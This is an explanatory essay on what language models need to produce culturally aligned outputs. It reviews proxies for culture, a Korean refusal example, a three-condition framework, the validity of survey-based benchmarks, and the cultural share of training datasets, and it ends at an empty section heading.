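# What language models need in order to produce culturally aligned outputs

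## Cultural alignment, necessity and substitution

Cultural alignment means making language models respond in ways that suit their users' cultures. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People around the world use the same few models for help with letters, medical questions and family quarrels. A fluent, accurate reply can still be wrong for the person who asked. It may be too blunt for the relative who will read it, or assume a holiday that the household does not keep. A *culturally aligned output* is a response that fits the norms, knowledge and ways of speaking relevant to the user and the request.

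That definition ties alignment to a single response. Researchers often tie it to a whole model instead. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, describe alignment with a culture as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs there about what is desirable and proper. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, focus more on the task, saying that a model must first recognise the social context and then interpret the task in light of it. This matters a lot for detecting hate speech but hardly at all for mathematics. Defining alignment for each response is more practical because the same user may want Korean etiquette in a note to an aunt and none of it in a job application to a Dutch firm, and no single score for how "Korean" a model is could cover both.

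### What researchers measure in place of culture

Nobody can measure fit with a culture directly, so researchers measure fit with a proxy that is easier to count, most often nationality. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality. Roughly 37% listed as a limitation that their proxy could not represent a whole culture or was too coarse to capture differences within a group. Proxies can also produce odd groupings, as in SeaExam, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for Southeast Asia that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*).

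Even a correct national label leaves open which of the nation's people it describes. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that when models were told to answer as members of a given community, their answers were closer to some of its subgroups than to others. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) defines a culture more broadly, by any combination of traits such as region, age, religion or shared interest, so dog lovers from Albuquerque count as one. Everyone belongs to many such groups, and almost everyone belongs to at least one that appears little in the training text, so a model that does well on national averages will still serve most people badly in some respect.

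Language, the other common proxy for culture, has the advantage of being present in every prompt, whereas few users mention their region or beliefs. But speakers of one language can belong to many cultures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Yet *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) labels cultures by language, so Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian cultures all become "Arabic". Improving a model's ability in a language also does not reliably align it with local values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared successive models from two families and found that agreement with local values rose with language ability for Portuguese but followed no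 consistent pattern for some other languages. Prompt language can also change a model's answers when the user's stated country stays the same. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that switching from English to the native language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's less so.

A third approach is to give the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real respondents, usually from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in dozens of countries since 1981. Trivial changes in format can shift the model's answers substantially, even though this approach looks more rigorous than a label. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in 180 opinion questions, or asked for a number instead of words, a model's answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114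 on a scale from 0 to 1).

A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how those answers relate to one another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models on 143 questions. In its best set-up, a Mistral model had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from American averages, about as close as Western countries are to one another. Libovický then measured how answers to different questions are related, for instance whether respondents who want a larger role for religion also hold traditional views of motherhood. On that measure the same model was 1.62 away from the Americans, while no two human populations in the comparison were more than 0.95 apart. The models in both experiments are old by now, and newer ones may do better. Doubts about whether survey scores measure cultural alignment are more lasting, and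 a recent result supports them. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, role-playing instructions improved some models' scores on a values questionnaire without consistently improving their open-ended answers.

The fourth proxy is lists of facts about foods, festivals, landmarks and table manners. These are easy to grade, but they tend to record what the majority does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that 97.1% focused on the majority. Fact lists also leave out judgement about when a fact applies. Zhou and colleagues distinguish knowing how to adapt to a culture from knowing when to, and mention users who want a system to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

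In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows", which seems fair. They are useful but not interchangeable. A report that a model became "more aligned" with Korea may mean that its survey answers moved closer to Koreans' answers, that it recalled more Korean dishes, or that it wrote better Korean, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

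### A message to an aunt in Seoul

For example, a woman in Seoul might write to a chatbot in Korean for help with a dinner invitation. Her father's elder sister has invited her for Saturday, and she does not want to go. She wants a message that declines politely without making up an excuse.

Linguists have studied refusals of this sort. Kwon (2004), in *Expressing refusals in Korean and in American English*, collected written refusals from 40 Korean speakers and 37 Americans. The Koreans refused outright much less often, frequently hesitated and apologised first, and softened their refusals more for people of higher status; the Americans often opened with a positive remark or thanks, and status made little difference to them. Wongsittikan (2022), in *Patterns in Declining an Invitation*, asked 60 Korean students to turn down a meal with a junior, a friend or a professor. The higher the inviter's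 standing, the more often the reply began with softening material and only then came to the refusal. (Neither study covers aunts, and both used imagined situations on paper. Applying them to an older relative is an inference, though a modest one, since age and status count for a great deal in Korean manners.)

Korean grammar also requires a choice of verb ending, which marks the speaker's relation to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six styles, two of which are going out of use. The niece's realistic options are roughly *hapsyo* (formal), *haeyo* (informal but polite) and *hae* (casual, for people on close terms), and most nieces would choose *haeyo*.

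The first of three drafts has faultless *haeyo* endings, but it opens with "I can't come on Saturday" followed by cheerful thanks, which is an American way of refusing. The model lacked the Korean norm for refusals. The missing requirement is *domain representation*, which means usable knowledge of the culture within a particular domain, in this case family invitations.

In the second draft, the apology correctly comes first, but the verb endings slip from *haeyo* into *hae* halfway through. The same model might explain correctly which style to use if the user asked. Its failure is in *output range*, the forms and layers of meaning it can produce, from levels of formality to indirectness, genre and dialect. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Korean assistants for cars and found that current models do not control speech levels consistently. Even the models used as graders confused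 neighbouring styles. Their agreement with human graders was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 once the researchers added a simple check of the verb endings.

The third draft gets the order and the endings right, but it gives a work deadline as an excuse. Reasons are a standard part of Korean refusals (Kwon gives the example of telling one's boss about a father's 60th birthday), so a model that follows the norm closely will tend to supply one. This user didn't ask for one. This is a failure of *intent adaptation*, which means fitting the response to what the user wants and to the cultural context that the request implies. The first two drafts would bother the aunt, but only the niece can see what is wrong with the third. An evaluator who saw the message without the request would miss the problem.

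The proxies "Korean" and "in Seoul" would not have helped much here, because they don't indicate how close the two women are, and closeness could make *hae* welcome. The user might equally be a Vietnamese woman writing to her husband's aunt. The language of the prompt is an *implicit cue*, or indirect evidence of cultural context, while "I live in Seoul" would be an *explicit cue*. Neither cue establishes the facts that determine whether *hae* is appropriate.

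### Where a model gets cultural information

Cultural information can reach a response by several routes. Pretraining, the first pass over general text, supplies most of it. Pawar and colleagues list Wikipedia and huge web collections among the usual sources, which developers filter when they want a model for one language or country. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, meet preferences and reason, can also add cultural information. Bagheri Nezhad describes two methods, preference ratings by native speakers and machine-written critiques of culturally poor answers. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned. Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one culture or task, which costs less and leaves the original weights unchanged. The other two routes don't change or add any weights. A user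 or developer can write the information into the prompt, or software can retrieve a document, such as a guide to Korean letters, and add it to the request. Prompting is popular among researchers, perhaps because it needs no training run. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 70 papers that propose some form of it.

### Necessary, sufficient, independent

A *necessary condition* is one that a result cannot occur without, and a *sufficient condition* is one that guarantees the result. Oxygen is necessary for a candle flame but not sufficient. Conditions are logically *independent* when meeting some of them does not entail meeting the rest. Each of the three drafts to the aunt fails a different requirement and meets the other two, so if all three drafts are possible, no requirement follows from the other two. Logically independent requirements can still be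 strongly correlated, and larger models may well improve on all three at once.

Independent things may also be able to substitute for each other. The petrol and the battery charge in a hybrid car are independent, and either can move the car. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) describes requirements much like the three above as "three independent necessary conditions". Necessity is the stronger claim because it means that none of the three can substitute for another.

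It is easy to confuse evidence that knowledge is insufficient with evidence that it is necessary. If a model has rich knowledge of Korea and still writes a bad message, knowledge is insufficient, but it may or may not be necessary. Testing necessity requires cases where the model lacks the knowledge. A single good message in such a case refutes the claim that knowledge is necessary, unless the model was just lucky. Bagheri Nezhad calls both multilingual ability and data quantity necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. Fluent models that mishandle local norms are good evidence that these are not sufficient. The evidence that they are necessary is largely that coverage in the training data strongly predicts performance, which doesn't show that good performance is impossible without it.

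In practice, a model can meet a requirement partially. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 0.9 for domain representation, 0.8 for output range and 0.1 for intent adaptation. A *compensatory* rule takes a weighted average, so high scores offset low ones; with equal weights, the result is 0.6. A *non-compensatory* rule takes the minimum, 0.1. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) lies between these two results.

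| Illustrative scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| First score raised to 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Third score raised to 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Third score cut to 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

Under the average, a developer gains as much from raising the best score as from raising the worst, while under the minimum, only raising the worst score helps. Under the rule in the middle column, a response that completely lacks one requirement fails, but above zero, a higher score on one requirement partly makes up for a lower score on another. So a requirement can be strictly necessary and still allow some substitution. Anyone who holds that no substitution is possible has to argue separately for the minimum rule, or for a threshold below which a response fails whatever its other merits.

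Some evaluators already penalize a single failure heavily. In *LoCar*, one sentence with the wrong verb ending fails the whole response on speech level, however good the other sentences are, and a response without meaningful information loses nearly all its marks for dialogue. The designers based these rules on their judgment of what a carmaker can tolerate. Whether Korean drivers judge replies as strictly is an empirical question.

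### Substitution, and meeting a requirement by another route

*Substitution* means making up for a missing requirement with more of another. Suppose a model's weights hold nothing about how Koreans decline invitations, but software retrieves a short guide explaining that the apology comes first, and the model writes a good message. The guide has met the requirement for domain representation rather than substituted for it, because it gave the model usable knowledge of the norm through the prompt instead of through training. A user who types "apologise first and use polite endings" also meets the requirement, though she has to make the effort herself. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) drew cultural norms from survey answers and either supplied them in the prompt or trained them into the weights. Both methods improved alignment with the survey.

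True substitution would require the norm to be absent from the weights, the prompt and any retrieved document, and the message to succeed anyway. For example, the model's deferential Korean might be so good that the aunt forgives a refusal in the first line.

Orlowski and colleagues write that the model must "contain" an internal representation of the cultural context. If "contain" is taken literally, a successful retrieval would count against them, since the model contained no such representation. Their condition still holds if it only requires usable knowledge. This second reading is more sensible, but a determined defender could then argue that every apparent counterexample met the requirement by some hidden route, and no experiment could refute the claim of necessity.

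Researchers can address this by deciding beforehand what would show that a requirement is missing, and checking for it separately from the final response. In the example of the aunt, they could quiz the model on how Koreans decline invitations, with and without the retrieved guide, and have Korean readers judge its messages under the same two conditions. If the model failed the quiz but still wrote good messages, that would suggest substitution. It would not prove it, because a model may have learned a pattern it cannot state, just as native speakers follow rules of politeness they would struggle to write down.

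Few studies are designed to test whether one cultural capability can substitute for another, which requires measuring at least two capabilities while deliberately holding one low. In Chakraborty and colleagues' survey, 82% of the papers that try to improve a system target exactly one cultural capability, as do 94% of those that propose ways to evaluate systems.

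## The case for three separate conditions

Orlowski and two colleagues, all at AI Singapore at the National University of Singapore, present their three conditions as necessary and independent, so meeting one cannot make up for missing another. They object that developers collect ever more cultural data without first deciding what a culturally aligned answer would look like. Uneven training text then in effect determines the model's target, while social scientists who have studied culture for decades are left out. The three conditions are meant to give developers a target.

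### Endless detail and limited scope

The argument starts by comparing culture to a fractal, a shape that is as intricate in a small piece as in the whole. Korean manners, for example, vary by region and generation, and even two sisters may disagree about how to refuse an invitation. Orlowski and colleagues infer that no model can represent a culture completely, however much data it learns from, and that developers should therefore choose a context of use and represent that. *Taming Cultural Fractals*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument by Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, suggests Indonesian business culture and Vietnamese family dynamics as contexts of a suitable size.

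Their second comparison is between a globe and a flat map. Every flat map distorts something. The Mercator map keeps angles right but makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, which is some fourteen times larger. Mapmakers can only choose which errors to accept for their purpose. Orlowski and colleagues want developers to accept distortion in the same way and concentrate on what the model writes.

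These two comparisons have different implications for narrowing the scope, though. Distortion on a map shrinks quickly as the area gets smaller, and a street plan of one town has almost none, so narrowing the scope solves most of the problem if culture is like the globe. But if culture is like a fractal, Vietnamese family dynamics are as inexhaustible as Vietnamese culture, and narrowing the scope achieves little by itself.

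The argument also needs a limit on detail. A surveyor with a one-kilometre ruler needs fewer steps to measure a bay than a whole coast, even though a shorter ruler would find more to measure in both. Orlowski and colleagues set such a limit by asking only that a model navigate social situations about as well as people do, and the earlier version names average human competence as the standard. Geertz, the anthropologist they draw on most, would probably have agreed. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), he called the analysis of culture "intrinsically incomplete" but also wrote that "it is not necessary to know everything in order to understand something".

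The condition on representation is roughly that the model should know the relevant part of a culture about as well as an ordinary competent person does. This standard is usable if it specifies which person. An ordinary Korean niece and an ordinary Dutch visitor to Seoul both know enough to get by, but only the niece could be trusted with the message to the aunt.

### A twitch, a wink and a thick output

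On this account, a model needs knowledge, but its response must also carry meaning. This condition draws on *thick description*, an idea Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined two boys who each rapidly contract the eyelids of one eye. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, and hiding it from everyone else in the room.

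Ryle then added a boy who rehearses a parody of a clumsy wink in front of a mirror. In a thin description, the boy is contracting his eyelids, while in a thick description, he is practising to make fun of someone. Geertz thought that anthropologists should write thick descriptions. His best-known example is the Balinese cockfight, which *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells. A man may bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly outmatched. The bet is absurd as gambling but makes sense as a way to show loyalty and save face.

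A *thick output* is a response that carries cultural meaning beyond surface correctness. Orlowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that translates accurately and also conveys respect, hierarchy and the relationship between the speakers. In the message to the aunt, putting the apology before the refusal is a courtesy that carries some of this meaning. She would learn the same fact if the refusal came first, but she would be snubbed.

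For Geertz, thickness is a quality of an observer's description of somebody's act. The borrowed term is applied to an act instead, because the message to the aunt corresponds to the wink and not to the anthropologist's account of it. An act can be very small and still be done well. A model could write a superb essay on Korean refusals and then write a clumsy refusal, or it could know little theory and write a plain two-line refusal that any Korean reader would find graceful. Orlowski and colleagues clearly care about the refusal itself, but the name they chose may lead readers to look for rich commentary.

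Schmer-Galunder extends the idea beyond the wording of a reply to what developers should aim for in general. She uses "thin alignment" to describe training systems on behavioural signals stripped of context, and she wants a "thick" alternative that attends to how values arise in social life.

The third condition is *prompt anchoring*, which means tying the response to the context and intent in the user's prompt. A model might know Korean etiquette and express it well, but still be no help to a Korean applicant who is writing to a Dutch firm. The table sets the three conditions beside the requirements from the previous section and the practical steps that *Taming Cultural Fractals* suggests.

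| Condition | Corresponding requirement | Suggested way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains a sufficiently scoped representation of the cultural context | Domain representation | Interviews, fieldwork and focus groups within a defined context |
| The model can generate outputs with layered cultural nuance | Output range | Training on the ratings of people who can recognise culturally grounded responses |
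| The output reflects the user's context and intent | Intent adaptation | Stating implicit context in the prompt; remembering earlier exchanges |

### Single interactions, whole models and benchmarks

Orlowski and colleagues conclude from these conditions that cultural alignment is not a "model-level property" and makes sense only for individual interactions, because users are the ones who find cultural meaning in a response. If so, general-purpose benchmarks cannot measure it. They depend on a prompt having the same right answer for everyone, but a response that suits one situation may be wrong in another. A model could answer 90% of a benchmark's cultural questions correctly and still lack depth. Orlowski and colleagues prefer feedback from users of varied backgrounds and ethnographic study of people using AI in everyday life.

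This criticism applies at least partly to existing benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 of them and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture either as facts to recall or as attitudes to match. Fewer treat it as something people do in particular situations.

More evidence that survey results shift with the way researchers ask comes from Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, who put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. They placed the answers on a well-known map that arranges countries along two lines, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Each model answered under 30 versions of the instructions, and answered one version ten times over. For each model and question, the researchers then calculated a ratio:

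*noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models*

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models that the survey is supposed to reveal. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between real countries. Khan and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to extrapolate from a few cultural dimensions to the rest. The resulting groupings were nearly random.

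Yet the experiment by Nguyen and Ahmad also suggests that models have broad tendencies of their own, although their exact coordinates are often unreliable. Two of the twelve models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, from American, European and Chinese developers, all landed in its self-expressive half when the instructions were neutral. The ratio doesn't reflect this shared lean because its denominator contains only differences between models. One small Chinese model also barely moved when the tone changed (0.11 units). Both findings are tentative because most of the twelve models were small and all are now dated.

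In any case, the conclusion doesn't follow from the three conditions. Two of them, representation and the capacity for thick outputs, describe the model. If a model has no information about Korean families, its tendency to fail on a whole class of requests is a property of the model. Besides, a property of single events can be averaged, as a surgeon's success rate averages the results of individual operations.

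*CuMA* (2026), which proposes a way of training models for several cultures at once, shows how a definition could work. It treats alignment as a matter of the conditional probability *P*(*y* | *x*, *d*), where *x* is the request, *d* is the user's demographic context and *y* is the response. For a mathematics problem, *d* should make almost no difference. For a cultural question, the best response changes with *d*, and a good model changes with it. Building on this, one could define a model's alignment over a set of interactions *D* as

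*A*(model, *D*) = the share of interactions in *D* in which the response suits the request and its context.

This score depends on both the model and *D*, so a model has a degree of cultural alignment only for a particular *D*, such as family letters in Seoul.

Orlowski and colleagues could probably accept this. When they insist on a bounded context, they are in effect asking for a well-chosen *D*, and in their earlier version they call for new benchmarks of thick outputs and of how well a response reflects its context. They also need an average of this kind. If nothing carried over from one interaction to the next, fieldwork with a hundred users would not help predict the next user's experience, and a hospital would have no basis for choosing between two chatbots.

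A benchmark in the spirit of their paper might keep the request fixed and vary the situation. The model would decline the same Saturday invitation from an elderly aunt, a close cousin and a Dutch manager, and people familiar with each relationship would judge the replies.

### What "necessary" and "independent" could mean

Orlowski and colleagues report no experiment, which is normal for a position paper, so their case rests entirely on reasoning. Their reasoning for necessity is rather thin. They argue that a model with excellent knowledge and a capacity for thick outputs still cannot guarantee alignment unless it anchors its responses in the prompt. This shows that knowledge and capacity are insufficient, but it does not show that either is necessary.

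People absorb much of their culture from daily life, and text records little of that context. *Taming Cultural Fractals* argues that if the missing information is essential for cultural alignment, a model that never encountered it in training cannot achieve alignment. But whether the information is essential is the point in dispute. The argument also overlooks information that a model receives later, through a prompt or a retrieved document.

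The paper's view that users attribute meaning to outputs creates a further difficulty. Taken literally, it would let a lucky twitch count as a wink. If the aunt's niece finds a message perfectly judged, the response has succeeded, whatever the model did or didn't represent. Geertz avoids this problem because he thinks meaning is public. A shared code settles what counts as a wink, so anyone who takes a twitch for a wink is mistaken. He also holds that nobody can wink without knowing what counts as winking. Adopting his view would give the paper a much firmer basis for claiming that knowledge is necessary, but it would also mean giving up the idea that the individual user decides what an output means.

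They might answer that they mean dependable success, not luck, and their talk of a model's "capacity" fits that reading. But dependable success over many interactions is a property of a model, and they say that alignment is not a property of a model.

"Independent" is just as unclear. The earlier version called the conditions "essential", and the longer paper adds "independent" without defining it. The word may mean only that the conditions are logically independent, or it may make the stronger and more practical claim that a developer can change one condition while leaving the others as they are. Training a model on ten thousand Korean family letters, for instance, would improve both its knowledge and its command of forms, while adding a note about refusals to the prompt would add knowledge and leave its command of forms much the same. So whether a developer can change one condition alone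 depends partly on the method used.

Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, propose a single capability instead of separate conditions. They call it *cultural reasoning* and define it as the capacity to recognise a culture's knowledge, values and norms and to adjust the output to what individual users expect. This definition combines domain representation with intent adaptation. The disagreement is partly about words, since a single skill, such as driving, can have parts that fail separately. Their review suggests that the parts of cultural reasoning do fail separately. It cites work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models recognised that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice accordingly. A model could also fail in the opposite way, by recognising that the niece wants to be polite to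 an elder but not knowing how Koreans show that politeness.

The separation is most doubtful between knowledge and thick outputs.

### Two readings of a thick output

If a thick output were defined as one that carries the cultural meaning that suits the situation, the condition would be trivial. It would mean only that a model must be able to produce culturally fitting responses in order to produce them, which is true of any ability. The conditions would also no longer be independent, because a model that reliably conveys the right meaning must already have usable knowledge of the culture.

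Orlowski and colleagues write that an output must be both thick and anchored in the prompt, which implies that a thick output can fail to fit the prompt. For example, a job application full of Korean deference would be thick but wrong for a Dutch firm. On this view, thickness means richness in cultural meaning, whether or not that meaning fits, so the definition is not circular.

However, the condition is then not always necessary. The applicant needs a plain letter, and a model that could write only plain letters might write it very well. Dutch plainness does have a cultural meaning of its own, but if that makes the plain letter thick, then every fitting response is thick by definition and the argument is circular again.

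The condition combines depth of meaning, or how much cultural significance a response conveys, with range of forms, such as formality, genre and format.

Depth is hard to score. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) describe thickness as a matter of degree, depending on how much context a description keeps. They add that a symbol can have several legitimate interpretations, as when a raised thumb means approval in one country and contempt in another. An answer key with one correct reading would miss the others. However, social scientists already write detailed guides for rating how strongly a feature is present in a particular situation, perhaps from 0 to 3. Kommers and colleagues suggest that language models could draft and apply such guides while people check a sample.

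*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2025) is a similar attempt, apparently made without knowledge of the three conditions, since it does not cite the paper on them. Vo and Koyejo asked ten models to judge cultural situations and explain their judgements in a few sentences, a method they call thick evaluation. Another model, GPT-5, scored the explanations from 0 to 1. The models did fairly well at interpreting cultural symbols, where the best scored 0.79, but worse at explaining norms specific to a subgroup, such as an ethnic or religious minority, where none scored above 0.58.

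Three trained raters also judged 400 of the responses. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 on whether an answer was correct and 0.65 on whether an explanation was specific enough to the subgroup. The two figures use slightly different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable. They suggest that people can judge this kind of depth with some consistency, but less consistently than correctness.

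Even so, Vo and Koyejo probably did not measure what Orlowski and colleagues had in mind. An explanation of a norm is a thick description in Geertz's original sense, but a model that explains a norm well may still apply it badly. For most of the measures, the scorer also compared each explanation with a reference description of the norm or symbol, so depth was scored as a kind of correctness. Vo and Koyejo conclude that their four measures capture skills that develop independently. But they applied each measure to a different dataset, so a model's uneven scores could reflect the datasets as easily as the skills.

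Range of forms is easier to test. A researcher can ask a model for the same refusal in polite *haeyo* endings, in casual *hae* endings, as a text message and as a formal letter, and count how many match the request. Because the request names the form, the model doesn't have to work out which one suits an aunt or which one the user prefers. A simple program can check many Korean verb endings. Features such as the structure of a conversation take more judgement to assess, but AlKhamissi and colleagues mention recent work that proposes measures for these too.

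This reading also removes the logical problems. A model could command every Korean speech level without knowing which to use with an aunt, or know which to use but be unable to sustain it for a whole message. The condition also doesn't restate the goal, because a message in flawless *haeyo* can still be inappropriate for any recipient. The claim that the condition is necessary becomes specific enough to test. If a request calls for *haeyo* and the model cannot sustain it, even extensive knowledge about refusals should not make the message appropriate. Experiments can check this by restricting the forms a model can use while keeping its knowledge high.

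Orlowski and colleagues might object that such a test examines only form. A twitch and a wink have the same form, and two messages with identical verb endings can differ greatly in warmth. They would be right, but Geertz himself observed that winking requires knowing both what counts as a wink and how to contract an eyelid. Control of form is the part of the condition with the best claim to be necessary, though a Korean reader would still have to judge whether a message with the right endings was kind.

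## The case for training data first

Orlowski and colleagues complain that developers collect cultural data without first deciding what they want it for. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), who work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, make nearly the opposite complaint in *The Culture Funnel*. They think most work on cultural alignment starts too late. Better prompts and similar techniques act on a finished model, so they can only bring out knowledge that the model already gained from its training data.

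The argument is strongest for conventions that nobody could guess. According to one etiquette guide, a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate to signify abundance and show appreciation. A model could not infer this from general principles of politeness or a perfect command of Arabic, so it needs text that states the convention.

English text often doesn't contain the local facts a model needs. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write factual questions from local sources in 11 languages, and looked for the answers in English. They found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. The 21 models they tested tended to do best in the languages that probably had the most training text, and web search helped little in the others. When the models received search results before answering, two gained 4 or 5 percentage points and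 a third gained nothing.

Chen and colleagues call local knowledge a necessary but not sufficient condition for cultural alignment. Their test can't establish that, because it consists of factual questions, which require local knowledge whether or not alignment does. A low score also doesn't always mean that training data is missing. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the score on Chinese questions fell from 43.9 to 11.3, while the score on Korean questions rose. The share of non-committal answers across all questions also rose, from 18% to 39%. The drop on Chinese questions is more likely due to greater caution than to a loss of Chinese training data.

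### Tagging 5.6 million items

To find out where culture occurs in training data, Sahu and colleagues used a language model, Cohere's Command A, to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The labels covered each item's subject, the place it concerned and the kind of culture it contained, if any. They took four kinds of culture from *Hire Your Anthropologist!*: knowledge (facts and traditions), preference (attitudes and values), dynamics (how people behave towards each other in a situation) and bias (stereotypes). A further label, "general culture", covers any other cultural content and is broad. An arithmetic problem about the cost of a wedding in India counts as cultural, as does a request to translate a passage from Russian into Korean, but a question about Mount Everest does not.

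Three native speakers of each of several languages labelled a sample as a check. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The annotators' agreement with one another on the culture label ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. The annotators agreed much more about places, with an alpha above 0.7 in every language except Korean.

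These figures for the culture label are poor, since researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions. But two annotators who disagree about whether a wedding custom is "knowledge" or "dynamics" still agree that it is cultural, and the study's main result depends only on that simpler judgement. The labels are therefore good enough to reveal a large difference between datasets, though too unreliable for judging a single item or making fine comparisons between kinds of culture.

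### Why the cultural share falls

In CulturaX, a collection of web pages for pretraining, 65% of the sampled items were cultural. The share was 12% in a dataset for training models to follow instructions, 18% in one for training them on which answers people prefer, and 0.8% in a set of worked problems for training them to reason. Sahu and colleagues call this drop the "culture funnel", although the share rises between the instruction data and the preference data, which developers usually use later.

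This is partly due to the subjects of the items. The table shows the percentage of cultural items by subject, with the last two rows calculated from the study's item counts.

| Subject | Pretraining | Instructions | Preferences | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88 | 49 | 36 | 26 |
| Social sciences | 87 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| General | 74 | 28 | 30 | 8 |
| Law | 58 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
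| Medicine | 30 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All items** | **65** | **12** | **18** | **0.8** |
| Mathematics and code as a share of all items | 0.1 | 50 | 9 | 93 |
| Cultural share of everything else | 65 | 21 | 20 | 3 |

Mathematics and code fill half of the instruction set and almost none of the pretraining sample. Removing them would raise the cultural share of the instruction set only from 12% to 21%, still far below the pretraining sample's 65%. The overall cultural share is 5.4 times lower in the instruction set than in the pretraining sample. The extra mathematics and code account for a factor of about 1.8, and the lower cultural share of the remaining data accounts for a factor of about 3.

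The same calculation shows that the preference data look more cultural than the instruction data because they contain far less mathematics. Without mathematics and code, the two sets have almost the same cultural share, and in the humanities, social sciences and law the preference data are less cultural. The reasoning set is 93% mathematics and code, but leaving those out raises its cultural share only from 0.8% to 3%. Most of the remaining items are about science and technology, and such items are seldom cultural in any of the datasets. The reasoning set's humanities and general items are also far less cultural than those in the pretraining sample.

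Some of the fall within each subject probably comes from the method. For pretraining, the tagger read whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but for the later stages it read only the prompts. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. Sahu and colleagues assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, so they regard their figures as optimistic. The figures can also be too low, because a request for a wedding toast may look neutral even though any good answer would be full of culture.

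Both figures also depend on how the data was sampled. The pretraining sample took 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up about 12% of it, far less than its share of the web. The 65% therefore describes an unusually even mixture of languages, and the cultural share of a typical model's pretraining text may be higher or lower. For the instruction set, the researchers left out the parts devoted to coding and software tools, so the cultural share of the full set is lower than 12%.

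The image of a funnel is also slightly misleading, because later stages add text with less culture in it but don't remove the cultural pages that a model has already learned from. They do harm only if they overwrite what the model learned earlier or train it to answer everyone in the same way. Fine-tuning can overwrite older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, but Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural knowledge models lose this way, or how much cultural data a model needs. Their own figure for pretraining is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the data lack culture. If two-thirds of the pages contain some, the shortage must lie in which cultures they cover and what they record about them.

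### More languages, more places

When Sahu and colleagues added the languages in each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, the cultural items covered more and more places, but the share of cultural items soon stopped growing. The instruction set covers 114 languages and is 12% cultural, while the Aya Dataset, a collection of prompts that volunteers around the world wrote by hand, covers 109 languages and is 68% cultural. The two differ in who wrote the text and why. For example, translating a set of mathematics problems into Korean adds a language but no information about Korea.

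The coverage is also uneven. India is the most common place in both the pretraining and the instruction data, and the 50 most common places in the pretraining sample include just one in Africa and one in South America. Among Spanish cultural items with a known place, 32% concern Spain and 13% concern Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Small cultures are doubly disadvantaged because much of the writing about them is in languages that are also rare in the data.

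The datasets also cover some kinds of culture more than others. Most cultural items in every dataset are facts or passing references. Items about behaviour between people, which would help with a message to an aunt in Seoul, are scarcer. Sahu and colleagues suspect that this imbalance is why models do better at cultural trivia than at social situations.

### Two training experiments

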